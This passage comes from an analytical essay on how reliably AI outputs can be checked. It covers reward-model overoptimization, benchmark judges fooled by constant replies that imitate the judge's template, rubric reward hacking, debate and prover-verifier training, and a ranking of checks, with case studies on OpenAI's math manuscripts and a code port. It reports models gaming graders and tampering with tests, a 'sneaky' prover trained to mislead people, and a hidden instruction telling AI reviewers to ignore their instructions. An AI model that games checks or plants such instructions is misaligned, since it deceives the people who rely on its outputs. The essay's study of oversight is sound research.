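where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge says the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. This replaces a vague question about quality with many narrow ones. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, a model judge with a narrow question, which features a text cited, did no harm.

### Higher scores, worse replies

Researchers had often noticed that a model gets worse when it is trained too long against a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the size of this effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with ratings from a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then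 optimized a language model to score highly on one of the smaller models while tracking its gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, so that $d$ grows as selection changes the outputs more. The gold score followed

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

when they kept the best of $n$ samples, and

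$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

under reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the peak comes at about 150 samples, and it would take about 24 million to undo all the improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

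Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked only like stopping early. Surprisingly, a producer five times larger did not overoptimize more, although it had less to gain. (The larger one had six billion parameters, so this says little about current systems.)

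If the small model's errors had been well-behaved random noise, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the gold score would have risen more slowly but never fallen. The errors exploited in training must therefore have been more systematic. The experiment also defines quality as whatever the gold model prefers, so it cannot reveal flaws that the gold model shares with the models that imitate it.

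Some newer training methods skip the reward model and train the producer directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, measured by GPT-4's preferences. Judges tend to favour long replies, so a common remedy is to correct for length, but this didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

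A developer can stop training at the peak, but finding it takes a better judge than the one used in training. For essays, that judge is usually a person, who can also be misled.

### A winning reply with no content

AI models prompted to act as judges became popular for ranking other models because their rankings closely matched human votes. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a program in three benchmarks that gives the same irrelevant reply to every question. A version of GPT-4 judged all three.

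| Benchmark | Best verified entry | Constant reply |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, mark out of 10 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's prompt template, so the judge treated part of the reply as the texts it was supposed to compare. An automatic search found a meaningless opening that made this work more often. The researchers ran the search on a public set of questions, which worked well enough that they never used the benchmark's own.

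The same layout almost always failed against two Llama 3 judges, with win rates of 2.9% and 0.4%. After a search aimed at each judge, the rates rose to 95.4% and 95.1%, so each judge preferred a fixed string of text to nearly every real answer. By the usual measure, the larger judge was as good as a person. In an earlier comparison, it had agreed with the majority of human annotators 68.8% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator.

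Zheng and colleagues tried keeping the exact wording of the judge's form secret, but a reply developed on rewritten versions of the form still won 92.1% of the time on the real one. They also tried filtering out improbable text, but the filter didn't catch the basic version of the trick. AlpacaEval already adjusts for length to stop models from winning with long-winded answers, but this adjustment raised the short constant reply's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

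A benchmark's operators could ban any entrant that gives the same reply to every prompt, but the cheating text also works when added to the end of a normal answer. Newer judges may resist this layout but still be fooled by others.

### Meeting the criteria without answering well

A rubric seems harder to game, because an empty reply repeated for every prompt should fail every criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that grading with a rubric can still fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or the reply may meet the criteria and still be bad.

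The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the training. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three panel models rejected.

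| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances before training, as a share of all verdicts: medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| The same: science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits rejected by the whole panel: medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| The same: science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, wrongly accepted a criterion in about one in ten of its medical verdicts on ordinary replies. By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong, yet the reward it gave kept rising. The model trained with it peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the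 weaker judge to about the same extent. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Most of the judge's mistakes were mundane. When a criterion required two things, the judge accepted replies that included only one. It also gave credit for claims that a reply only hinted at, and for remarks that were on the right topic but made a different point.

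A better judge does not fix a bad rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel's models chose the trained model's replies on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared the replies without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised the replies' scores for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered them for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

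The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward including something. Rubric writers can easily list the facts and warnings a good answer should include, but they can't list every falsehood or digression it should leave out. A model can therefore earn marks by adding material, and replies did become longer and contain more incorrect claims after training. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, since they did not rerun the training with reweighted rubrics.

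Adding up rubric points can also reward the worse answer. Suppose a rubric for a patient with chest pain gives 10 points for saying to call an ambulance at once, and 2 points for each of 12 pieces of background advice. A reply that covers all the background but never mentions the ambulance scores 24 out of 34. A reply that says to call the ambulance and gives two pieces of advice scores only 14, though it is the one that might save the patient. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in a medical model trained on such totals. One of the model's replies to an emergency did not mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the reply met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the lost quality, while making the replies shorter recovered almost none.

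Other repairs change what the producer trains against. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric keeps changing, but this cannot penalise a fault that none of the criteria mention. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts. To make such remedies easier to test, Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model begins to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

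### Why five judges may be worth little more than one

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of bad essays. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad essays will be accepted by all three. But if half of each judge's false acceptances come from a blind spot they all share, every judge will accept the same 5% of bad essays. All three will then agree to accept slightly more than 5%, and a hundred judges would still accept 5%.

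Judges from the same model family may share blind spots because they started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same human choices, or trained on one another's outputs. If the people who made those choices preferred confident prose, every judge trained on their choices will tend to score it higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested groups of reward models as a defence against overoptimization. Groups did better than single models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in the final stage of training. But some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made similar mistakes.

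The rubric experiments are weaker evidence for the same point. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the different kinds of mistake were almost identical. The evidence is weaker because both models are from OpenAI, and because two judges can make the same kinds of mistake on different replies. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that even their panel of models from three companies might make some of the same mistakes as the judges it was checking.

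Model families differ in some of their weaknesses, which is why the GPT-4 trick failed on Llama. A judge from another company is therefore a useful check on a producer that has trained against only one judge. Like a code monitor, it becomes less useful if its scores become part of the reward.

### Giving the producer an opponent

The main proposal for overcoming a judge's limits is to have another AI system look for flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained to win.

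In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If each system always makes its strongest reply, the judge can decide from this one line of argument, without knowing about passports beforehand or hearing every argument for every destination.

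The mathematical version replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm. Suppose a system called Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one, and she splits that half again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's total was right, she can answer every challenge truthfully, so Bob cannot win.

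Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE by hearing two sides debate it. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomical amount of time. As far as anyone knows, a judge who hears only one side can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs that are quick to check.

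"AI Safety via Debate" presents its complexity-theory results as analogies, because they assume that the players find the best moves and that the judge decides the final small dispute correctly, and trained models and human judges don't meet those assumptions. Outside mathematics, whether debate works depends on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In the paper's experiment with images of handwritten digits, debaters revealed six pixels to a weak judge, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not misreport a pixel's colour, but in a debate about a book the judge has never read, they could misdescribe the text.

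Even in theory, an honest debater may need an enormous amount of computation to refute a lie. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount, even against a dishonest one with far more.

Their protocols don't solve the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater can break a claim into hundreds of plausible steps in such a way that neither side can find the one that is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the mistake.

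*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be right, instead of having to find the wrong one. If one of an argument's hundred steps is wrong and nobody can tell which, the opponent can give each step a 99% chance of being right. Those estimates imply one expected mistake, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover can object that a particular estimate is too low, but it can't tell the steps apart either, so it can do no better than choose one at random.

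This protection can also reject a correct argument, since one with a hundred essential steps could get the same 99% estimates. The guarantee therefore covers only claims with a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds when the estimates are slightly wrong. It is unknown whether most true claims about law, medicine or economics have such arguments.

Experiments with debate are encouraging on questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used questions about stories that the judge, also a model, could not read. The judge became more accurate when the debaters were trained to win, but not when a single model was trained to persuade it without an opponent. That fits Wen and colleagues' finding that people became worse at judging a model trained to convince them. But an earlier study, with shorter debates,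 found that debate didn't help human judges.

Developers training on debates would also lack enough human time to judge them all. Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict the human verdicts, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If that assumption is wrong, both debaters will learn to exploit the same reward model, and neither will have a reason to point out a flaw that doesn't affect the model's verdict.

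### Practising against a cheat

Kirchner and colleagues trained an AI judge, a small "verifier" model, partly on solutions written to fool it. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that also scored highly. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

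Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the procedure also produced a model that was good at misleading them.

Retraining the verifier requires labels showing which solutions are wrong. Nobody has such labels for advice on whether to close a factory, and substituting another judge's opinions would teach the verifier that judge's mistakes.

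### Cross-examination

Questioning a model doesn't require training anything. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model challenged the weakest claim for up to 12 rounds, then accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers treated an answer as reliable if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it.

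On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. The method marked 77% of the answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points higher than the rate for the other answers. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini instead, it marked only 43% as reliable, but 97.6% of those were correct.

These results are useful for deciding which answers to recheck, but less impressive as a test of soundness. Out of 100 of Sonnet's answers, about 23 were wrong. Haiku marked about half of those as reliable, even though nobody was trying to fool it.

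Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the randomly chosen checks on a conference schedule, tested what happens when the answering model deliberately defends a wrong answer. They tried two fixed strategies on GPQA, and the questioning model accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs under one and 9.1% under the other. Both rates are lower than the rate for Sonnet's unintended mistakes. A model's unintended mistakes fall on questions that are hard for it, which the questioning model may also get wrong, while the deliberate wrong answers included easy questions.

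A producer could exceed both rates, because both strategies were written in advance and the model following them had no training in which defences work. A producer that adapts can drop defences that fail. If each new defence had an independent 9.1% chance of success, ten attempts would give the producer about a 61% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted, and reinforcement learning could raise the chance for each attempt. The producer can also influence what the questioner asks next through its replies. The guarantee for the conference schedule needs a limit on false acceptance that holds after every possible exchange, and a model's opinion of an argument has no such limit.

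Cross-examination also depends on what the questioner knows. Sedoc and colleagues repeated their test on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. With weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were no more likely to be correct than rejected ones, and sometimes less likely. The questioner could still ask for more detail and notice contradictions, but it could not tell a true claim from a false one that was consistent with what the other model had said.

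## The domains ranked again, and which superhuman outputs can be accepted

Each of the five domains has at least two checks that behave differently when a producer is selected for passing them. A proof kernel can correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Tests work much better when the agent cannot tamper with them. Some short answers can be checked directly, while others need an answer key. A single definite event is harder to fake than a good track record. People or models may judge an essay.

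The table ranks these ten checks twice. The "ordinary" rank reflects how often a check gives the right verdict on outputs made without regard to it. The "optimized" rank reflects how far a user can rely on an acceptance when the producer has searched or trained for outputs that pass. Neither rank accounts for speed, and both are judgements based on uneven evidence. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Output and check | Which wrong outputs pass? | How hard are they to find? | Does the error persist? | Can people repair it later? | What does one failure affect? | Ordinary rank | Optimized rank |
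|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that carries its own check | None, unless the checking program has a bug | Impossible without a bug | Yes | Yes: fix the program and recheck | Work that uses the answer | 1= | 1 |
| Formal proof of an agreed statement | None in the logic, but a kernel bug can let through any statement | Hard, though AI systems found several bugs in 2026 | Yes | Yes: fix the kernel and recheck | Every result that builds on it | 1= | 2 |
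| Definite prediction, one event | Those the resolver gets wrong | Hard without influence over the resolver | Seldom | Yes, if the evidence survives | Decisions made before the event | 3 | 3 |
| Bare answer compared exactly with a key | One for each wrong key | Hard without seeing the key | Yes | Yes: correct the key and rescore | One question, or a trained model | 4 | 4 |
| Track record of forecasts | Lucky records and uninformed strategies | Easy unless a better rival takes part | Luck fades but strategies persist | Yes: ask new questions and add rivals | Every later forecast people trust | 8 | 5 |
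| Match between a formal statement and the question | Proofs of weakened or misread statements | Easy: a prover finds them without trying | Yes | Partly: the corrected statement needs a new proof | Every result that builds on it | 7 | 6 |
| Code with tests the agent cannot reach | Programs that fail only on untested inputs | Often cheap | Yes | Partly: rare failures escape new tests | Everyone who runs the program | 5= | 7 |
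| Essay judged by people | Many persuasive mistakes | Ordinary training finds them | Mostly, and readers share them | Only if other evidence turns up | Readers and their decisions | 9= | 8 |
| Code with tests the agent can reach | Any program | Easy once the agent finds the loophole | Yes | Yes: isolate the tests and rerun them | The agent's behaviour on new tasks | 5= | 9= |
| Essay judged by models | Many, including some with no content | Automatic search finds them | Yes | Only with reliable labels | Every system trained on the verdicts | 9= | 9= |

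Some of these ranks assume that the key is secret and correct, that the forecaster cannot influence the event, and that the track record comes from fresh questions that rivals also answered. They also assume that someone other than the producer fixed the formal statement before the work began.

### Which checks fall furthest?

Tests that an agent can reach fall furthest in the ranking, from joint fifth to joint ninth, while tests out of reach fall only from fifth to seventh. Whether the tests can be reached makes no difference for ordinary outputs, because an honest programmer leaves the tests alone. It matters a great deal once a model has been trained to pass the tests, as with the small model that learned to replace its grader on most new problems.

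Checking answers against a key stays in fourth place. A producer can guess, memorise or exploit the matching, but no wrong value passes if the key is correct and the comparison is exact. The check falls to the bottom if a language model does the matching, because some models accept a blank reply.

Track records gain three places, mostly because other checks get worse. Definite events stay third. The usual ranking puts them lower, partly because their results come late, but those results are mostly right.

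Formal proofs stay near the top only when their statements are easy to review. A proof about newly invented definitions belongs in sixth place, while a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can keep second. Answers that include their own check rank first because users have to trust less software than they do with formal proofs.

Ranking the domains by how much reliability they lose gives a different order. Model judges already rank last, so they can't fall further, but some lose nearly all their value. Llama-3-70B graded ordinary answers well but accepted most replies that contained no answer. Human readers had less reliability to lose, since those in Wen and colleagues' study accepted over 40% of the model's wrong answers even before its training.

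A proof assistant's kernel can lose reliability more abruptly than any other check, because its approval is no evidence of a valid proof if the producer knows of a bug that lets it prove False. The kernel still ranks second because such bugs take skill to find and people can recheck old proofs.

### How far to trust the ranking

Researchers have measured the effort of attacking these checks in units that can't be converted into one another. Rajan reported an attack's cost in cents per weak test suite. Wen and colleagues needed a training run, and Zheng and colleagues used an automatic search for text that fools a judge. The accounts of Lean's kernel bugs include no cost figure.

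Domains could be compared by how much an attacker must spend, on average, to get the first false acceptance. If an attempt costs $a$ dollars and succeeds with probability $s$, the expected cost is $a/s$. At $2 an attempt and one success in 500, that is $1,000. No study seems to have measured this cost with the same attacker in several domains.

The closest work is an audit by Arunkumar and colleagues, who scored every faulty checker on the same set of constructed explanations before training any model. Some explanations were faithful, some padded and some plainly wrong. How often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations, together with whether it was too generous, helped predict whether a model would exploit it. But all the checkers judged the same kind of task, and the audit needed an exact oracle, which essays don't have.

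Without a common measure of how hard each check is to fool, neighbouring ranks could easily change places. I am least sure about ranking the match between statement and question above isolated tests. I am more confident about the two ends of the table, because a false factorisation cannot survive multiplication and a blank reply takes almost no effort to produce.

Developers repair checkers, so evidence of old loopholes can make current checkers look worse than they are, but a repair may not last. Amrollahi and colleagues recount that when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, an early set of programming problems, about a third of the solutions that had passed then failed. Extra tests for SWE-bench later exposed 92 wrong patches. Each expanded set of tests is still finite and can have gaps of its own.

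Fixing kernel bugs also takes time. If dishonest producers find six bugs in a year and can exploit each for a week before anyone fixes it, the kernel is unreliable for up to six weeks, or about 12% of the year. Mathematicians can probably tolerate that because they can recheck proofs later, but a faulty program that controlled a machine during those weeks may have done damage that rechecking can't undo.

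Finally, a producer may not be trying to cheat. Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when models translated logic problems into Lean, and Zhang's small models did not learn to exploit scattered gaps in tests. But some producers cheat deliberately. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Nick Brown, who investigates suspicious research, found an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure in a scientific paper. The instruction, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, told the reviewer to ignore its other instructions and give a good review. The publisher has retracted the paper.

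How outputs were selected matters more than whether the model intended to deceive. DeepSeek's prover exploited a faulty tactic because training rewarded proofs that compiled, whether or not the model had anything like an intent to deceive. The ordinary rank applies if nobody has used the check, or one with the same weaknesses, to train the producer or choose among its outputs. Users can rarely find that out, so it is safer to assume the optimized rank.

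### Checking what nobody can follow

With a superhuman output, the check has to work without anyone understanding the output. People must still understand what the check compares it with.

An answer that people can check directly, such as the factors of a huge number, meets both conditions. A formal proof meets them when people can read its statement and the definitions behind it. A definite prediction meets them only after the event. Before then, a user can consult the forecaster's track record, which helps if the new question resembles the old ones.

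Bare answers rank high, but superhuman ones can't be accepted because there is no answer key for a question that nobody can answer. Superhuman code can be accepted only in part, because somebody has to know what the right results are. Superhuman essays and advice can't be accepted, because their judges have to understand the content.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's 722 math manuscripts, released on October 6, 2026, are a useful test because they mix two kinds of check. They fall into 372 families, some with Lean proofs and others with only ordinary mathematical writing. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

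Reports differ on the share of results that were formalized. Hindustan Times counted 127 solutions with Lean proofs at the time of release, about a third of the total. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half the results lacked full verification. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. These figures may count different things, but by any of them, a large part of the release relied on proofs written in ordinary prose.

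OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and hasn't published the failures, which matters for the unformalized results. If the model failed on some 3,600 problems and OpenAI's filter let through 1% of the failures, the release would contain about 36 wrong results. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the filter's real error rate. Zvi also quotes a prompt that told the model it was meant to resolve a problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open, which may have given it little encouragement to admit failure.

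OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release. All three were affected by the same sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. According to Infobae, some of the later corrections addressed errors that had invalidated a paper's conclusions. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits its internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

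All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, but this is very weak evidence for formal checking because the three withdrawals trace back to one mistake. If between half and two thirds of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, a mistake placed at random would fall in that group between half and two thirds of the time. The good reason to trust the formalized results more is how Lean's kernel checks proofs.

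The same mistake shows how errors spread through a collection like this. If a new paper relies on five unformalized results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript, so readers can at least trace what depended on the old version.

Human readers have made slow progress with the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have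 deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

He might have deleted a correct proof. Bad writing is a reasonable sign of bad mathematics when people are the producers, but it is less reliable for a model that can find a proof and explain it terribly. Asking a model doesn't settle the matter either. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and the model dismissed at least one high-profile result as a serious hallucination. That rejection was wrong if the result is correct, and it may have been only a lucky guess if the result is incorrect.

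The formalized results still need some reading, but less. In August, OpenAI had published ten results and formalized all of them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company's commentary on that release, calculates that a reader must check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI also takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness. At a similar ratio, October's 127 results would have required checking about 150 statements, which specialists could manage.

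They would be checking what each theorem states, not the argument in the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. It also matters who chose the questions. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the October problems itself, because the questions are so specialised. If so, it could have chosen questions it was able to answer. Such theorems can be true and valuable, but they are weaker evidence of the model's ability than the same number of theorems on problems fixed beforehand.

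I would therefore accept a formalized result once specialists have reviewed its statement and current versions of more than one kernel have checked the proof. I would treat an unformalized result as a conjecture with a detailed argument in its favour. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first, and the ranking supports his view.

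OpenAI handled its next large claim differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that on October 26 the company said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct, decides what to do with it. Five experts with plenty of time are better judges than Wen and colleagues' rushed readers, but even they could easily miss a mistake in a proof that long. If the committee only reads the proof, its approval will be the kind of evidence that ranks eighth.

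### A port accepted on tests

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. A port of it to another programming language involved 535,496 lines of code, and its developers accepted the result largely on tests. Relying on tests is understandable, because one person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 1,070 hours, or nearly 27 working weeks, to read that much code.

A port is easier to check than most new software because the old program shows what the right results are. Developers can run both versions on the same fresh inputs and compare the results, without having to understand the new code. If 3,000 random inputs produce no differences, they can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on fewer than about one such input in 1,000.

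The comparison covers only behaviour that the test inputs trigger. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a program that saves a record and then updates its index in a separate step. It passes ordinary tests, but a power cut between the steps leaves the index wrong. Other bugs appear only when several tasks run at once and finish in a particular order. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random, so a flaw that affects one input in a billion can still be a serious security hole. And if the old program has a bug, a perfect port will have it too.

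Whether a port like this deserves seventh place or joint ninth depends on how much access its producer had to the tests. If the tests ran in a separate environment, with some held back, passing them is fair evidence that the port behaves like the original in ordinary use. If the producer could edit the tests or the program that ran them, someone should rerun untouched copies of both before relying on the result. I would accept such a port for work where a crash is only a nuisance, but I would want much more evidence before using it to protect anything valuable.

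### Moving a task to a sounder check

A user can sometimes change the request so that a better check applies. Often the simplest change is to ask for a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check.

Suppose a workshop earns $3 on each chair and $5 on each table. It has 10 hours of labour and 14 planks. Each item takes one hour, a chair takes one plank and a table takes two. An AI system recommends 6 chairs and 4 tables, for a profit of $38. Anyone can confirm that this plan is possible, but that doesn't show that it is the best one. The system can prove that by supplying two multipliers, 1 for labour and 2 for planks. With $c$ chairs and $t$ tables, the limits are $c+t\le10$ and $c+2t\le14$. Adding the labour limit once and the plank limit twice gives

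$$3c+5t \le 10+28 = 38.$$

No plan can earn more than $38. The same method works with thousands of products and limits, where no person could find the best plan by hand. The method checks the plan only against the figures supplied, so if the profit on a table is really $2, the certificate proves a limit for the wrong problem.

When no short certificate exists, the user can ask for a formal proof. A system could guess the number of colours in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three statements, one for each possible value, and required a proof or disproof. But a system with a correct argument may still fail, because it also has to formalize any standard results the argument uses that are missing from Lean's library. This can take more work than the new idea.

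For code, the main drawback of requiring a proof is that users would have to reject correct programs that lack one. In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment, a developer who required proofs would have rejected about 80% of the Claude Opus 4.6 programs that passed the tests on Verina, and all but one of those that passed on VeriBench, though many of the rejected programs may have been correct.

Reviewing the specification takes less computing and more expert attention. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. For another, the answer depended on what Erdős had meant by "density", and the system proved the statement under one reading and disproved it under another. For their own benchmark, software translated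 17 problems that had no formal version, and Bloom reviewed every translation. He runs the website that collects Erdős problems, and few subjects have a reviewer so well placed.

A formal specification can also catch bugs that tests miss. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote specifications by hand for six bugs from the projects behind SWE-bench. In each case, the specification distinguished the faulty code from the later fix, while the project's own tests did not. The researchers chose these cases to make this point, so the result doesn't show how often specifications would catch what tests miss, but it does show that the method can work on ordinary software as well as textbook exercises.

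Holding back tests is simpler. Developers can give the agent one set of tests to work with and keep another for the final check, but they have to keep replacing the final set because its results gradually reveal what it tests.

Waiting for an event takes time, and sometimes the chance to act passes. If a hospital tries an AI system's new treatment schedule in two wards before the other twenty, it will learn something in a few months, but patients in the other wards will go without a possible improvement. Users can also ask an adviser to attach dated predictions to its advice. If it says that a price cut will bring back customers, it should say how many and by when. An adviser can still build up a record it hasn't earned by influencing the result or choosing only easy predictions.

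A user can check some parts of an essay more reliably than others. For example, a program can look up whether every cited work exists. Retraction Watch reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million medical papers, which found that one in 277 papers published in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Looking up references removes one easy way to appear well informed, but it doesn't show that the works support the essay's claims. A page of genuine references may also make readers trust the rest of the essay too much.

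Some tasks allow none of these methods. Moral questions, such as whether a country should accept more risk for the sake of later generations, have no certificate and no agreed specification, and no event will settle them. Events will eventually settle a forecast for 2100, but too late for anyone deciding now. A capable AI system may still give excellent advice on such questions. People can use the parts of its reasoning they can follow and test themselves, but they have no check that would justify accepting the rest.
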